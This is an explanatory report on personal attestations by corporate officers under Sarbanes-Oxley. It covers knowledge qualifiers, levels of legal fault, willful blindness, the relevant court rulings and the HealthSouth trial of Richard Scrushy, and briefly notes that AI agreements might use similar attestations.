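# Knowledge qualifiers, sub-certifications and willful blindness in corporate attestations

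## What an attestation is and five ways to sign a false one

An attestation is a signed personal statement to an authority that certain facts are true. Typically a law requires a senior officer of a company to declare that the company has obeyed some rule, or that a report it has filed is accurate. Many statutes call this statement a certification. An international agreement on AI could also use attestations. An officer of an AI developer would attest that the company had stayed within the agreed limits, and a verifier (the state or international body that checks compliance) would rely on that attestation for whatever it could not check directly.

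An officer can sign a false attestation without penalty if they did not know it was false. That is often fair, but the officer may have promised only "to the best of my knowledge", the facts may have stayed with subordinates who signed limited statements of their own, or the officer may have deliberately avoided finding out.

### Why a named person has to sign

A company is already responsible for its own false statements, so it isn't obvious what a personal signature adds. The reasons for requiring one are clearest in the United States in the summer of 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. In late June, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 945 large companies to swear to the accuracy of reports they had recently filed. Harvey Pitt, then SEC chairman, wanted them to swear that the numbers were correct and that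 they had "left nothing important out", according to CU Times' *SEC publishes list of companies ordered to certify accuracy and completeness* (2002).

Most of these officers had already signed at least some of the reports. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2002) told its clients that the earlier signatures were "on behalf of" the company, while each officer would now sign individually and under oath, with separate civil and criminal penalties for a false oath. A personal statement also makes a prosecutor's job simpler. Because it records what was claimed, by whom and when, the prosecutor mainly has to prove what the signer knew on that date, rather than reconstruct who inside the company decided to publish a false figure.

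The other main purpose of an attestation is to make the signer look at what they are signing. In 1980 the SEC began to require top officers and a majority of directors to sign the annual report, expecting that people who had to sign would pay more attention. In 1998 it proposed that signers also certify that they had read the document, but most commenters objected to the administrative burden and the added liability. When the SEC returned to the idea in June 2002, in the proposed version of *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002), it replied that an officer who saw this work as an "administrative burden" had misunderstood the job.

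Ropes & Gray suggested that the two officers conduct such a review by writing to everyone with a direct role in preparing the filings, holding a meeting to go through them, meeting the outside accountants, and keeping a record of all of it. The order itself required only "a review of the covered reports". The other steps were precautions, which is roughly what a regulator hopes to encourage by requiring a signature.

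A signature can also strengthen the signer's position inside the company. In 2022 the US Justice Department planned to make chief executives and chief compliance officers certify their compliance programmes when a company settled a case. Covington's *DOJ Signals Requirement for CEOs and CCOs to Provide Compliance Program Certifications* (2022) quotes an official who denied any wish "to put a target on the back" of compliance officers and said the aim was for them to "have a seat at the table". The requirement could plausibly have that effect, because someone who must sign has a reason to demand answers first, and colleagues who need the signature have a reason to give them.

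### The Sarbanes-Oxley certifications

Congress made personal certification permanent in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 30 July 2002. Under Section 302, the principal executive officer and principal financial officer of a company that files periodic reports with the SEC must each sign a certification in every quarterly and annual report. The final version of the SEC's *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002) requires each officer to state that he or she has reviewed the report and that, based on his or her knowledge, it is not materially false or misleading and fairly presents the company's finances. The officers also take responsibility for the procedures that bring information to them, and state that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses in internal controls and any fraud involving management. They may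 not change the form's wording, and Ropes & Gray noted that nobody may sign it under a power of attorney.

Section 906, part of the federal criminal code, requires the same two officers to add a shorter statement to every periodic report that contains financial statements. They certify that the report meets the legal reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's condition and results. An officer who certifies knowing that the report falls short faces up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine, and one who does so "willfully" faces up to twenty years and $5 million, according to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*. The two certifications are legally separate, but since 2003 companies have had to file both as exhibits to the report, under the SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003). In May 2026 the SEC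 proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Both certifications would apply to the half-yearly reports, according to White & Case's *SEC proposes to allow semiannual reporting for domestic issuers*.

Rules of this kind may not make executives more accountable, although their drafters hoped they would. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore used a temporary and largely arbitrary exemption from one key provision of the Act to compare two groups of companies that had to correct their published earnings. After such a correction, exempt companies became 45% more likely to replace their chief executive, while companies bound by every provision became 26% less likely to do so. This suggests that visible compliance can shield an executive from blame, but the comparison covers the Act's governance rules as a package, so it can't isolate the effect of the signature.

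### A scale of fault

Whether a false signature leads to a penalty depends on the state of mind the law requires. The table lists five levels, from least to most blameworthy. Most of the examples adapt one about customers at a crowded rooftop restaurant, from the Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026).

| Level | What it means | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability | The person's state of mind is irrelevant | A by-law fines anyone whose glass falls from the roof, and a freak gust takes a glass out of a careful customer's hand |
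| Negligence | The person is unaware of a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed | A customer puts a glass on the ledge and never considers that someone might knock it off |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead | A customer considers exactly that, and leaves the glass there |
| Willful blindness | The person believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately acts to avoid learning it | A customer who is almost sure that people are standing below pulls down the blind, then tips the glass over the edge |
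| Knowledge | The person is aware that the fact is so | A customer sees the crowd and drops the glass on it, without particularly wanting to hurt anyone |

The definitions of negligence, recklessness and knowledge follow the *Model Penal Code*, a model criminal statute that the American Law Institute produced in 1962. The Code also has a level above knowledge, purpose, but it matters little here because someone who knows that a statement is false needs no further aim to sign it falsely. For both recklessness and negligence, the Code requires a "gross deviation" from proper conduct, so a small lapse is not enough. Civil law generally requires less.

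The Code treats willful blindness as a form of knowledge rather than as a separate level. Under one clause, someone who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". US courts apply a stricter test that also requires deliberate steps to avoid the truth, and the table uses that test.

Under the Code, proof of a higher level of fault satisfies a lower one, so a law that punishes negligence also punishes recklessness and knowledge. If a law doesn't specify a state of mind, the default is recklessness. The Code allows strict liability when the legislature plainly intended it, but then reduces the offence to a "violation".

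The Code is only a model. Many American states have adopted versions of it, but US federal law has no uniform definitions of these terms, and each statute uses its own. *Mens Rea*, the older and longer Congressional Research Service paper, describes courts struggling with words such as "willfully", which has meant different things in different statutes. The name of a standard is therefore a poor guide to who is liable under it, and it helps to test the standard on some fixed cases.

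### The five signers

Suppose a law requires the officer in charge of a chemical plant to sign this sentence each year: "This plant has released no banned chemical." One year the plant releases one through a faulty valve, so the sentence is false no matter who signs it. Here are five officers who might have signed it.

- A has read the laboratory result that shows the release, and signs anyway.
- B has heard from a foreman that the valve almost certainly leaked. B tells the laboratory to hold back its results until after the filing date, and signs.
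- C has heard the same thing from the same foreman. The laboratory is one telephone call away. C doesn't make the call, and signs.
- D has heard nothing and never thinks about the valve. But the monthly stock figures on D's desk show far more of the chemical going into the plant than the process could use, and any competent officer would have asked why. D signs.
- E checks the stock figures, asks for the laboratory results and questions the foreman. A technician has doctored both sets of records, the foreman lies, and E signs in good faith.

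A has knowledge, B is willfully blind, C is reckless and D is negligent. Only strict liability reaches E. Each legal standard discussed below is assessed by which of the five it catches.

The hardest distinction is probably between B and C. They had the same information and did the same harm, and differ only in that B gave an instruction while C did nothing. C might well count as knowing about the release under the *Model Penal Code*'s high-probability clause, since the foreman said that a leak was almost certain. C probably would not under the courts' stricter test, because C took no step to avoid the truth.

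C and D differ more in blame but may be even harder to tell apart, since their files could be identical. The difference between them is one conversation with a foreman. Enforcing a standard that covers C but not D therefore depends on whether the foreman remembers that conversation and will talk about it. This is a practical argument for setting the standard at negligence, where the stock figures alone might prove the case.

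Should the law punish E as well? Under strict liability, the authority doesn't have to prove an officer's state of mind, and officers have a reason to keep checking even after they have taken reasonable care. US law accepts strict liability for some offences involving explosives and toxic substances, on the theory that anyone who handles them should expect regulation. But E did everything one could ask, so punishing E seems unjust. It may also discourage careful people from taking a post that requires the signature.

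The release and the false statement about it are separate wrongs, and a law can require a different level of fault for each. Negligence is rarely enough for a US federal crime, but *Mens Rea* points to an exception for certain discharges of pollutants. An officer like D could in principle be charged for the release but not for the signature.

### Three sources of the gap

The signer of a false attestation can escape punishment because of the statement's wording, the structure that carries information to the signer, or the signer's own conduct. Each of these problems needs a different remedy, and fixing one can leave the others in place.

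Take the wording. If the plant officer signs that "to the best of my knowledge" the plant has released nothing, then the sentence is literally true when D or E signs it, unless a court reads into the phrase a promise to have looked. The SEC was frank about this in its June 2002 proposal. It called the proposed certification "subjective in nature" and said that officers would not have to inquire separately into information they did not have. (It did expect them to ask about anything in the report that they did not understand.)

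Removing the knowledge qualifier from the statement does not help much if the offence itself requires knowledge. Under Section 302, the officer certifies the report based on the officer's knowledge. The statement required by Section 906 has no such qualifier, but the section's penalties apply only to an officer who certifies "knowing" that the report is deficient. D and E therefore escape criminal punishment whether or not the statement is qualified.

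Reporting structure matters because the head of a large organisation sees very little at first hand. Suppose the plant's laboratory reports to a regional manager, who tells head office each quarter that there are no significant issues. The chief executive could read every page that arrives and still learn nothing about the valve, even if nobody meant to hide it. Whether that signer is D or E depends on whether the law makes the signer responsible for the reporting channel as well as for the information that comes through it. Section 302 partly does this by requiring officers to certify that they have designed procedures to ensure that material information reaches them, and that they have evaluated how well those procedures work. A chief executive who signs that without any evaluation makes a false statement about his or her own actions, and can hardly claim not to have known it was false.

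In B's case, the problem comes from the signer's conduct. Even if the wording were unqualified and the laboratory's reporting line worked perfectly, B would still be ignorant, because B told the laboratory to wait. That instruction at least leaves a witness. An officer with more authority or foresight could instead arrange for laboratory results to stop at a deputy's desk every year, and would then never need to hold back a particular result. From outside, that officer looks like the victim of a bad reporting structure, and there is no obvious act to which a rule against deliberate avoidance would apply.

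## What "to the best of my knowledge" promises and how courts read it

If the plant officer signs only "to the best of my knowledge", the statement describes both the plant and the officer's state of mind, and whether it is true depends on how a court reads the phrase. US courts have interpreted such phrases in many securities cases, because company officers have signed similar statements since 2002 and investors have often sued over them.

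### Three statements side by side

The SEC put a knowledge qualifier in its one-time order of June 2002. A month later, Congress worded the qualifier slightly differently in Section 302 and left it out of Section 906. The Section 302 rows below follow the version the SEC adopted in August 2002.

| Statement | What the officer declares | Knowledge qualifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2002 order | The reports contain no material untruth or misleading omission | "To the best of my knowledge, based upon a review of the covered reports" |
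| Section 302, paragraph 1 | The officer has reviewed the report | None |
| Section 302, paragraph 2 | The report contains no material untruth or misleading omission | "Based on my knowledge" |
| Section 302, paragraph 3 | The financial information fairly presents the company's condition | "Based on my knowledge" |
| Section 302, paragraph 4 | The officers are responsible for controls that bring information to them, and have designed and evaluated those controls | None |
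| Section 302, paragraph 5 | The officers have told the auditors and audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud involving management | None |
| Section 302, paragraph 6 | The report indicates whether controls have changed significantly | None |
| Section 906 | The report fully complies with the reporting rules and fairly presents the company's condition | None |

The qualifier in the SEC's *Statement Under Oath of Principal Executive Officer and Principal Financial Officer* (2002) also required the officer's knowledge to rest on a review of the reports, so an officer who had not read them swore falsely regardless of what the accounts contained. Section 302 puts that requirement in its own paragraph. An officer who signs without reading the report makes a false statement in the first line, which has no knowledge qualifier.

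In Section 302, only the two paragraphs about the report's accuracy have a knowledge qualifier. Most of the others concern the officers' own actions, but they are weaker than they look. For example, officers certify that they designed controls "to ensure" that information reaches them, which can be true even if the controls later fail.

The SEC expected officers to review their companies' reports, not to audit them personally. In its *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements*, the SEC estimated that the one-time statement would take about 25 hours. For Section 302, it described the work as "reading and thinking critically about" each report, and allowed five extra hours for a foreign company's annual report. It prescribed no procedure for the review.

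Officers cannot add their own caveats to the prescribed wording. Under the 2002 order, anyone who would not swear to the exact text had to swear instead to the facts that would make it incorrect. The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Commission Order No. 4-460* (2002) records that the staff told officers to stop inserting even the harmless words "as defined below". An officer who tried to qualify the oath in a cover letter would be listed in an "all other" category on the SEC's website and have to explain what was wrong with the reports. Griffin (2003) counted 695 companies with a deadline of 14 August 2002. Of these, 631 filed on time, but only 334 certifications met the requirements by the end of the next day. The ban on rewording the Section 302 form is equally strict and covers even changes that appear inconsequential.

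### Actual and constructive knowledge

Neither the order nor Section 302 defines "knowledge". Merger agreements often do, because the company being sold makes dozens of statements about its own affairs, and the buyer may be able to claim money or walk away if they are false. Some contracts count only actual knowledge, meaning what named managers knew on the day of signing. Others also count constructive knowledge, meaning what those managers would have learned from a reasonable inquiry.

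Under an actual-knowledge clause, the plant officer's sentence is plainly false only when A signs it. B and C could argue that they had heard about a leak but never saw a result. Under a constructive-knowledge clause, the sentence is also false for B, C and D, since each would have found the leak by asking. It is still true for E, who did ask.

The contract in *Glazer Capital Management v. Magistri* (2008), a case decided by the Ninth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the western states), shows how much these words can matter. InVision, which made explosives detectors for airports, agreed in March 2004 to sell itself to General Electric. The contract stated, without a knowledge qualifier, that InVision was complying in all material respects with all laws and with the rules on accurate bookkeeping. Its statement that no director, employee or agent had broken the anti-bribery law applied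 only "to the Knowledge of the Company".

In July InVision disclosed possible bribery by its foreign sales agents. Its share price fell by more than six dollars, and investors sued. The Ninth Circuit held that the investors had adequately alleged that the unqualified statements were false, because the SEC had found that InVision broke the bookkeeping rules. The court called the qualified statement about bribery "a closer question" and left it undecided. The trial judge had read an unwritten "as far as we know" into the promise to obey all laws. The appeals court objected that this seemed to confuse whether a statement is false with whether the speaker knew it was false.

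A knowledge qualifier is more or less meant to introduce that confusion. An authority could otherwise show that the plant officer's statement was false by testing the river, but with the qualifier it has to investigate what the officer knew to establish even that.

### Certifications as opinions

US courts treat many qualified statements as opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court described three ways an opinion can violate securities law. First, the speaker may not hold the opinion. Second, the statement may contain a false fact. For example, "I believe the plant is clean because the laboratory tested the water" is false if the laboratory did not test the water. Third, the opinion may mislead by omission, because a reasonable investor assumes that a formal opinion rests on a "meaningful" inquiry and is consistent with the information the company already had.

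So a qualified statement carries an implied promise that the officer has looked into the facts. Proving that an officer broke that promise is hard, as investors in the insurer AmTrust found. In April 2017 AmTrust corrected five years of accounts. It had recorded most of its revenue from administering extended warranties on the day of sale instead of over the life of the contract, and had booked some staff bonuses in the wrong year. It had overstated its 2015 net income by almost 12%. The investors sued over several things, including the Section 302 certifications that the chief executive, Barry Zyskind, and the finance chief, Ronald Pipoly, had signed.

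Part of the suit relied on Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers false statements in the documents used to sell new shares. Investors don't have to prove intent. The company is liable almost automatically, and most other defendants are liable for negligence. A false certification should therefore have been easy to challenge.

But in August 2023 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, held that the words "based on [the] knowledge" of the officer marked the certifications as opinions. The investors therefore had to allege facts suggesting that the two officers disbelieved what they signed or had made no meaningful inquiry. AmTrust's later change of mind did not prove earlier disbelief, and the only sign of a poor inquiry was that what the officers certified was wrong. The qualifier thus made the signers' state of mind relevant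 to a claim for which Congress had largely made it irrelevant.

The investors did have one fact that suggested fraud. Years earlier, the SEC had told Warrantech, a warranty company that AmTrust later bought, to stop using the same accounting method. AmTrust knew this and went back to the method anyway. The court thought negligence or changes in accounting rules were more plausible explanations than fraud.

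The court also treated the paragraphs about controls as opinions, even though they contain no knowledge qualifier, because they convey management's subjective judgments. Deleting "to the best of my knowledge" therefore may not turn every attestation into a statement of fact. It does so for "This plant has released no banned chemical", but "This plant's safety procedures are effective" might still count as an opinion.

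On 31 October 2024, the Second Circuit amended the decision, which lawyers often cite as *New England Carpenters v. DeCarlo*. The amended version, *New England Carpenters Guaranteed Annuity and Pension Funds v. AmTrust* (2024), revived a fraud claim against AmTrust's auditor, BDO, but left the ruling on the officers' certifications in place. The Supreme Court refused to hear BDO's appeal in October 2025. Carlton Fields' *Justices' BDO Denial May Allow for Increased Auditor Liability* notes that auditors can still rely on the opinion defence if they sincerely and reasonably believed what they signed.

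The Second Circuit acknowledged that BDO's audit report looked much like the officers' certifications. But the investors could say far more about how BDO had reached its opinion. They alleged that its partners had signed working papers without reviewing them. According to a newspaper report, staff had loaded unfinished documents into the firm's software to get the right time stamp and completed some of the work later. The SEC had also found that the partners broke auditing standards. The investors had no similar details about Zyskind and Pipoly, and in US securities fraud suits, investors generally can't demand a company's internal documents until the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss. An officer's failure to inquire may therefore stay hidden.

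### Warnings the signer ignored

Investors more often sue under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the general ban on securities fraud. They must prove scienter, the guilty state of mind a fraud claim requires. Since 1995 they have also had to allege facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter before the case can go forward. Many have offered the Section 302 certification as such a fact. They argue that an officer who claimed to have reviewed the report and built a system for bringing in bad news must have known the report was false.

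Appeals courts have not accepted this. In *Garfield v. NDC Health* (2006), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, reasoned that accepting it would turn every accounting error at a public company into evidence of fraud. A certification helps prove scienter only if the signer was "severely reckless", for instance because "glaring accounting irregularities or other 'red flags'" gave reason to suspect a problem. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, took the same view in 2007 in a case against Integrated Electrical Services, its chief executive and two of its finance chiefs. Zito explains in *SOX 302 Certifications* that the shareholder had not clearly linked the certified statements about controls to the company's accounting problems.

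The Ninth Circuit adopted the *Garfield* test in the InVision case. Sergio Magistri, InVision's chief executive, had signed both the merger contract and a Section 302 certification, and the investors argued that his controls must have alerted him to the bribes. The Ninth Circuit disagreed. People who pay bribes through foreign agents tend to hide them from their own colleagues, and the sales director who approved these payments earned most of his income from commissions. General Electric found evidence of the bribes fairly early in its own checks, but the court thought this showed at most that Magistri should have known. The investors' argument was also weak because the SEC had found that InVision lacked effective controls for detecting bribery, so it's hard to see why those controls would have alerted him.

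A certification can still help show scienter when there is other evidence. In a 2006 case against Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon trial judge found that the certifications and the investors' other allegations together supported a strong inference of scienter. Courts may also assume that officers saw a warning if it was prominent enough. Applied Signal, a contractor, failed to report accurately that customers had ordered it to stop work, and the Ninth Circuit thought it would be "absurd to suggest" that top management didn't know about those orders.

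A trial judge in Washington state discussed deliberate ignorance more directly in a 2006 case against WatchGuard. The investors argued that Congress had passed Sarbanes-Oxley to end the "head-in-the-sand" defence. The judge agreed that a certification makes it somewhat more reasonable to infer that an ignorant officer was deliberately reckless. But the investors still needed facts suggesting that the officer knew the truth, or that the officer's head was "at least deliberately recklessly buried" in the sand, as Zito quotes the ruling.

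Under these tests, C is at serious risk of liability if the foreman testifies, because a warning that the valve almost certainly leaked is a very clear red flag. D's position is less certain. Someone who "should have suspected" sounds merely negligent, though D did have the stock figures on the desk. The irregularity has to be glaring, and the Second Circuit repeated in the AmTrust case that even a "heightened form" of negligence is not scienter. D would probably avoid liability if the figures were off by a tenth, but might not if they were off by a factor of ten.

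### What the SEC has to prove

The SEC can also charge an officer directly under Rule 13a-14, the rule that requires the certification. The leading decision is the Ninth Circuit's *U.S. Securities & Exchange Commission v. Jensen* (2016). Peter Jensen and Thomas Tekulve ran Basin Water, a company that made water treatment units. The SEC alleged that Basin had reported revenue from sales that were not final, and from sales to shell-like entities that paid with money Basin had lent them and did not expect to get back. They persuaded a trial judge that Rule 13a-14 required them to file a certification but did not let the SEC sue them under the rule if it was false.

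The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that "one cannot certify a fact about which one is ignorant" and that officers may not sign "without a sufficient basis to believe that the certification is accurate". A signature also means that the signer has read the document. On this view, an officer needs both a sincere belief that the certification is accurate and grounds for that belief.

The majority did not decide what the SEC must prove about the officer's state of mind, since neither side had argued it, but noted that another appeals court had required no scienter under a related rule. Judge Bea, writing separately, would have required knowledge or at least recklessness. He argued that the word "false" implies some culpability. When the SEC issued the rule, it listed several ways in which a false certification could lead to liability, and he read each of them as requiring knowledge or recklessness.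 If Bea is right, the SEC can reach A, B and C. If the rule requires no guilty state of mind, the SEC can probably reach D as well, because someone who ignores contradictory stock figures hardly has a sufficient basis for signing.

The SEC has not always enforced Section 302 as strictly as it could. Zito reviewed the first five years of enforcement and thought the section implied strict liability. But in those years the SEC had brought false-certification charges only alongside an alleged fraud or a significant accounting irregularity, as in its cases over backdated stock options at Brocade and Mercury Interactive. He described the certification charges as "piled on".

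### Should the statement be absolute?

The best argument for a qualifier is that nobody who runs a large company can personally check all of it. An officer who signs an absolute statement is partly guessing, and even E would sign a falsehood. A qualified statement is also more honest, because what the authority gets is one well-placed person's belief.

A qualifier gives that person a reason to learn less. This was obvious as soon as the 2002 order appeared. Board Options' *CEO and CFO Certification of Securities Filings*, a guide for directors, includes the question "Am I better off if I know nothing?" Lawyers advised officers against staying uninformed. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here*, for example, recommended that an officer be able to give a basis for believing each statement in the report. This is good advice, but after the AmTrust decision an officer who ignores it may never have to give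 that basis in a private suit.

The statement doesn't need a qualifier to protect E. The law can require an unqualified statement but punish only people at fault, as Section 906 does with its criminal penalties. The authority can then establish that the statement was wrong, and demand a correction, before anyone argues about what the officer believed. Companies do make unqualified statements when the stakes are commercial. InVision, for example, told General Electric that it was complying with all laws.

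Some consequences are also fair even when an officer is not at fault. Under Section 304 of Sarbanes-Oxley, if misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must repay bonuses and share-sale profits from the twelve months after the faulty report. The Ninth Circuit held in *Jensen* that this applies even if they took no part in the misconduct. Taking back a bonus that E might never have earned on accurate figures is much easier to defend than fining E or banning E from office.

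### Which signers a bare qualifier catches

Suppose the plant officer's sentence begins with "to the best of my knowledge" and no other rule requires an inquiry. The phrase could mean "I know of no release". In that case only A has clearly lied, and the authority would need a doctrine that treats deliberate avoidance as knowledge to hold B liable. The phrase could also mean "I believe there was no release", which is closer to how the Second Circuit read Section 302. Under that reading, B and C also lied, because both thought a leak was almost certain.

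D and E sincerely believe the sentence on either reading. D might in theory have broken the implied promise of a meaningful inquiry, but someone outside the company would have to find out how little D did. In practice, a bare qualifier catches A if the laboratory result is found in A's files. It may catch B and C if the foreman talks, and B is more exposed than C because the laboratory staff can describe the instruction to wait.

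## Criminal cases over false certifications and the HealthSouth acquittal

Section 906 allows prosecutors to seek prison for an officer who signs a false certification. In the best-known attempt, they charged Richard Scrushy, founder of the rehabilitation hospital chain HealthSouth. He was the first chief executive charged under Sarbanes-Oxley. Five of his former finance chiefs testified against him, but the jury acquitted him on every count.

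### What "knowing" and "willful" require

To convict an officer under Section 906, prosecutors must show that the officer signed the certification, that the report broke the reporting rules or materially misrepresented the company's finances, and that the officer knew this when signing. The maximum prison sentence rises from ten years to twenty if the officer acted "willfully".

The drafting is odd because the higher tier also requires knowledge. It covers an officer who "willfully certifies" a report "knowing" that it falls short, so "willfully" has to add something, but Section 906 doesn't define it. Judge Karon Bowdre, who presided over Scrushy's trial, interpreted the word in a November 2004 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*. She first wrote that it means "volitionally, intentionally, and not by accident",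 which adds very little because officers hardly ever certify accounts by accident. She then accepted the government's much stricter summary, which says the officer must also know that the law forbids a false certification and must specifically intend to break the law. On that reading, an officer who knew the accounts were wrong but thought the signature was a harmless formality would commit only the lesser offence.

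In both tiers, the officer must know that this particular report is materially wrong, not just that the accounting department is careless. If the plant officer's attestation worked the same way, A would be guilty, and B would be guilty only if the court treated willful blindness as knowledge. C, D and E would not be guilty. A law review comment, *Executive Certification Requirements in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2003), argued that Congress should extend the crime to recklessness, which would cover C. It predicted that executives would take more care over accuracy if they could go to prison for ignoring a risk.

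### The fraud and the charges

HealthSouth published false accounts for about seven years. According to the Department of Justice's 2003 indictment, *United States of America v. Richard M. Scrushy*, accounting staff in Birmingham, Alabama, produced internal reports of the company's real results. When the results fell short of Wall Street's expectations, senior officers told the staff to make up the difference.

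HealthSouth, like other American hospital companies, charged insurers more than it expected to collect and subtracted the expected shortfall from its revenue. One method of inflating profits was to understate this shortfall, which didn't require inventing patients. The staff then made false entries for assets such as property and cash so that the books balanced. The scheme added about $2.7 billion in fictitious income. CBS News reported in *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Acquitted* that the participants called themselves "the family" and their invented numbers "pixie dust".

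The scheme collapsed in March 2003. FBI agents searched the headquarters, the SEC sued, HealthSouth fired Scrushy, and the first of fifteen former executives pleaded guilty. Prosecutors indicted Scrushy that autumn on 85 counts, which they cut to 58 the following September. Three of these alleged willful false certification and could cover only the last few months of the fraud, because Section 906 didn't exist before 30 July 2002. The Department of Justice also alleged that Scrushy had persuaded other officers to keep signing false certifications and reports by telling them there was a plan to take care of the fraud and reminding them that they had already broken the law.

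Scrushy asked Bowdre to dismiss the three certification counts, arguing that Section 906 was unconstitutionally vague. He objected to the phrases "fairly presents" and "in all material respects". He also said that "willfully certifies" could not define a crime, because certifying something is an innocent act.

Bowdre rejected all of these arguments. Settled case law already defined a material fact as one that would probably matter to a reasonable shareholder. Auditors had long used "fairly presents", and Congress had used similar words in its pension and investment laws. Many crimes also consist of an ordinary act done with a guilty mind. Her closest comparison was a tax law, in force since 1954, that punishes people who willfully sign a return they don't believe to be true.

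The state-of-mind requirement also helped Section 906 survive a vagueness challenge, since people punished only for knowingly doing what the law prohibits can hardly complain of a lack of warning. But the same requirement gave prosecutors a burden of proof that they acknowledged was heavy. A law that criminalized careless certification would be easier to enforce but harder to defend against a claim of vagueness.

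### The trial

Testimony began in January 2005. Neither side disputed that there had been a fraud. Prosecutors described Scrushy as signer A of the five signers, and his lawyers described him as signer E.

All five finance chiefs tied Scrushy to the scheme. One of them, Michael Martin, testified that he and a colleague told Scrushy about a fraudulent $300 million write-off, and that Scrushy replied, "Damn, you guys are good." This comes from a Reuters report reprinted in Corporate Medicine's *The Richard Scrushy Fraud Trial*, a critic's collection of press coverage.

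Much of the other testimony depended on what euphemisms meant. Martin said he and Scrushy never used the word "fraud" and instead talked about needing to "help the numbers". Aaron Beam, the first finance chief, conceded that Scrushy had never explicitly told him to do anything illegal, according to The Vindicator's *Scrushy fraud trial continues*.

The secret recordings were ambiguous too. Bill Owens, another of the finance chiefs, had taped Scrushy for the FBI over two days in March 2003. On the tapes, Scrushy warned that if Owens went public, "everybody goes down". A guilty man might well say this, but so might a chief executive who had just learned how much trouble the company was in. Inge Johnson, the federal judge who refused the SEC's request to freeze Scrushy's assets in 2003, had called one recording "ambivalent at best".

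Leif Murphy, a former treasurer who was never charged, was probably the prosecution's best witness. In July 1999 he calculated that honest earnings would be 72 cents a share below analysts' expectations, and that only "fabricated earnings" could fill the gap. He testified that he showed Scrushy the analysis and urged him to publish accurate figures, and that Scrushy shouted at him. Murphy resigned in early August. But he admitted on cross-examination that two weeks after resigning he had falsely certified that HealthSouth was meeting the terms of a $1.75 billion loan.

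The defence said that "the family" had deceived Scrushy, the board, the auditors and the regulators. A forensic accountant told the jury that HealthSouth had more than 2,500 bank accounts, and that the conspirators could have beaten "the world's greatest internal controls". Scrushy's lawyers also attacked the witnesses personally. Owens, for example, had lied to the board about a $1.3 million loan and failed to file his federal tax returns on time for about nine years.

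One defence witness gave direct evidence of Scrushy's ignorance. Jim Goodreau, the former head of security, testified that in August 2002 Owens told him about accounting problems and said Scrushy didn't know about them. Prosecutors had little chance to challenge this testimony. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Advice to Delay From Scrushy Lawyer* (2005), defence lawyer Jim Jenkins recalled that a prosecutor began asking Goodreau about Enron, a subject Bowdre had banned. The cross-examination ended there as a sanction.

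The jury began deliberating on 19 May with 78 pages of instructions and a verdict form containing 247 questions. It soon asked for an explanation "in layman's terms", and reported several times that it could not agree. On 22 June Bowdre replaced a sick juror and told the jurors to start again. Six days later they acquitted Scrushy on all 36 remaining counts.

Press coverage leaves it unclear whether the instructions allowed the jury to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as instructions in some other executives' trials did. Such an instruction probably wouldn't have mattered much. The finance chiefs said they had discussed the fraud with Scrushy directly, so jurors who believed them could find that he knew about it without relying on deliberate ignorance. Without the finance chiefs' accounts, there was little evidence that he had suspected anything.

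The closest thing to such evidence came from Teresa Sanders, the chief internal auditor until 1999, who reported directly to Scrushy. She testified that her staff could not see the general ledger, where the fraud took place, and that they checked hospitals against a 50-point list that included looking for litter. A chief executive who wanted to stay ignorant might arrange his auditors' work this way, but the prosecutors' explanation was that Scrushy knew about the fraud and was keeping the auditors away from it.

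### Why the jury acquitted

One juror told reporters, "The fraud was there. The smoking gun wasn't," according to Fox News' *HealthSouth Founder Scrushy Acquitted on All Counts*. Eight jurors said key witnesses were not credible and too little evidence linked Scrushy to the fraud, the Southeast Missourian reported in *Scrushy acquitted on all counts in HealthSouth fraud*. These remarks are about the fraud as a whole and do not mention the certifications.

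The jurors' comments suggest that the prosecution failed to convince them that Scrushy knew the accounts were false, and that the strict reading of "willfully" made little difference. Jurors who thought he knew, but doubted that he meant to break the law, would presumably have talked about his intentions.

Scrushy's knowledge was hard to prove because most of the witnesses who implicated him had pleaded guilty and hoped for lighter sentences. Another judge had already treated three of the finance chiefs leniently. According to Corporate Crime Reporter, Jenkins told a conference of defence lawyers that the government couldn't corroborate the witnesses with a single document. This slightly overstates the problem, because Murphy had prepared a notebook that described the fraud in 1999. But the notebook mainly proves what Murphy knew, and the jury still had to rely on testimony that Scrushy had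 seen it.

Many outsiders blamed the jury. John Coffee, a securities law professor at Columbia, told the Los Angeles Times (*Hometown Victory for Scrushy*) that jurors with business experience in a neutral city would have reached "a pretty quick conviction". Scrushy had given more than $20 million to charity. He joined a predominantly black church around the time of his indictment and preached at several others in the months before the verdict, according to PBS NewsHour's *Ex-HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Found Not Guilty on All 36 Charges*. The final jury had seven black and five white members.

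Jenkins disputed this explanation. He pointed out that many people in Birmingham had lost money on HealthSouth shares, that the white foreperson supported acquittal early on, and that one of the two jurors who held out for conviction was black. He was hardly neutral, but other proceedings give him some support. Johnson, who ruled on the asset freeze without a jury, also found that the finance chiefs who had pleaded guilty were not credible. But two federal judges who sentenced HealthSouth executives said openly that the person most responsible had escaped punishment.

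Another Alabama jury, in Montgomery, convicted Scrushy of bribery in June 2006 (Department of Justice, *Former Alabama Governor Don Siegelman, Former HealthSouth CEO Richard Scrushy Convicted*, 2006). So some Alabama jurors were willing to convict him, though Montgomery was not his home town and the bribery charge was much easier to understand.

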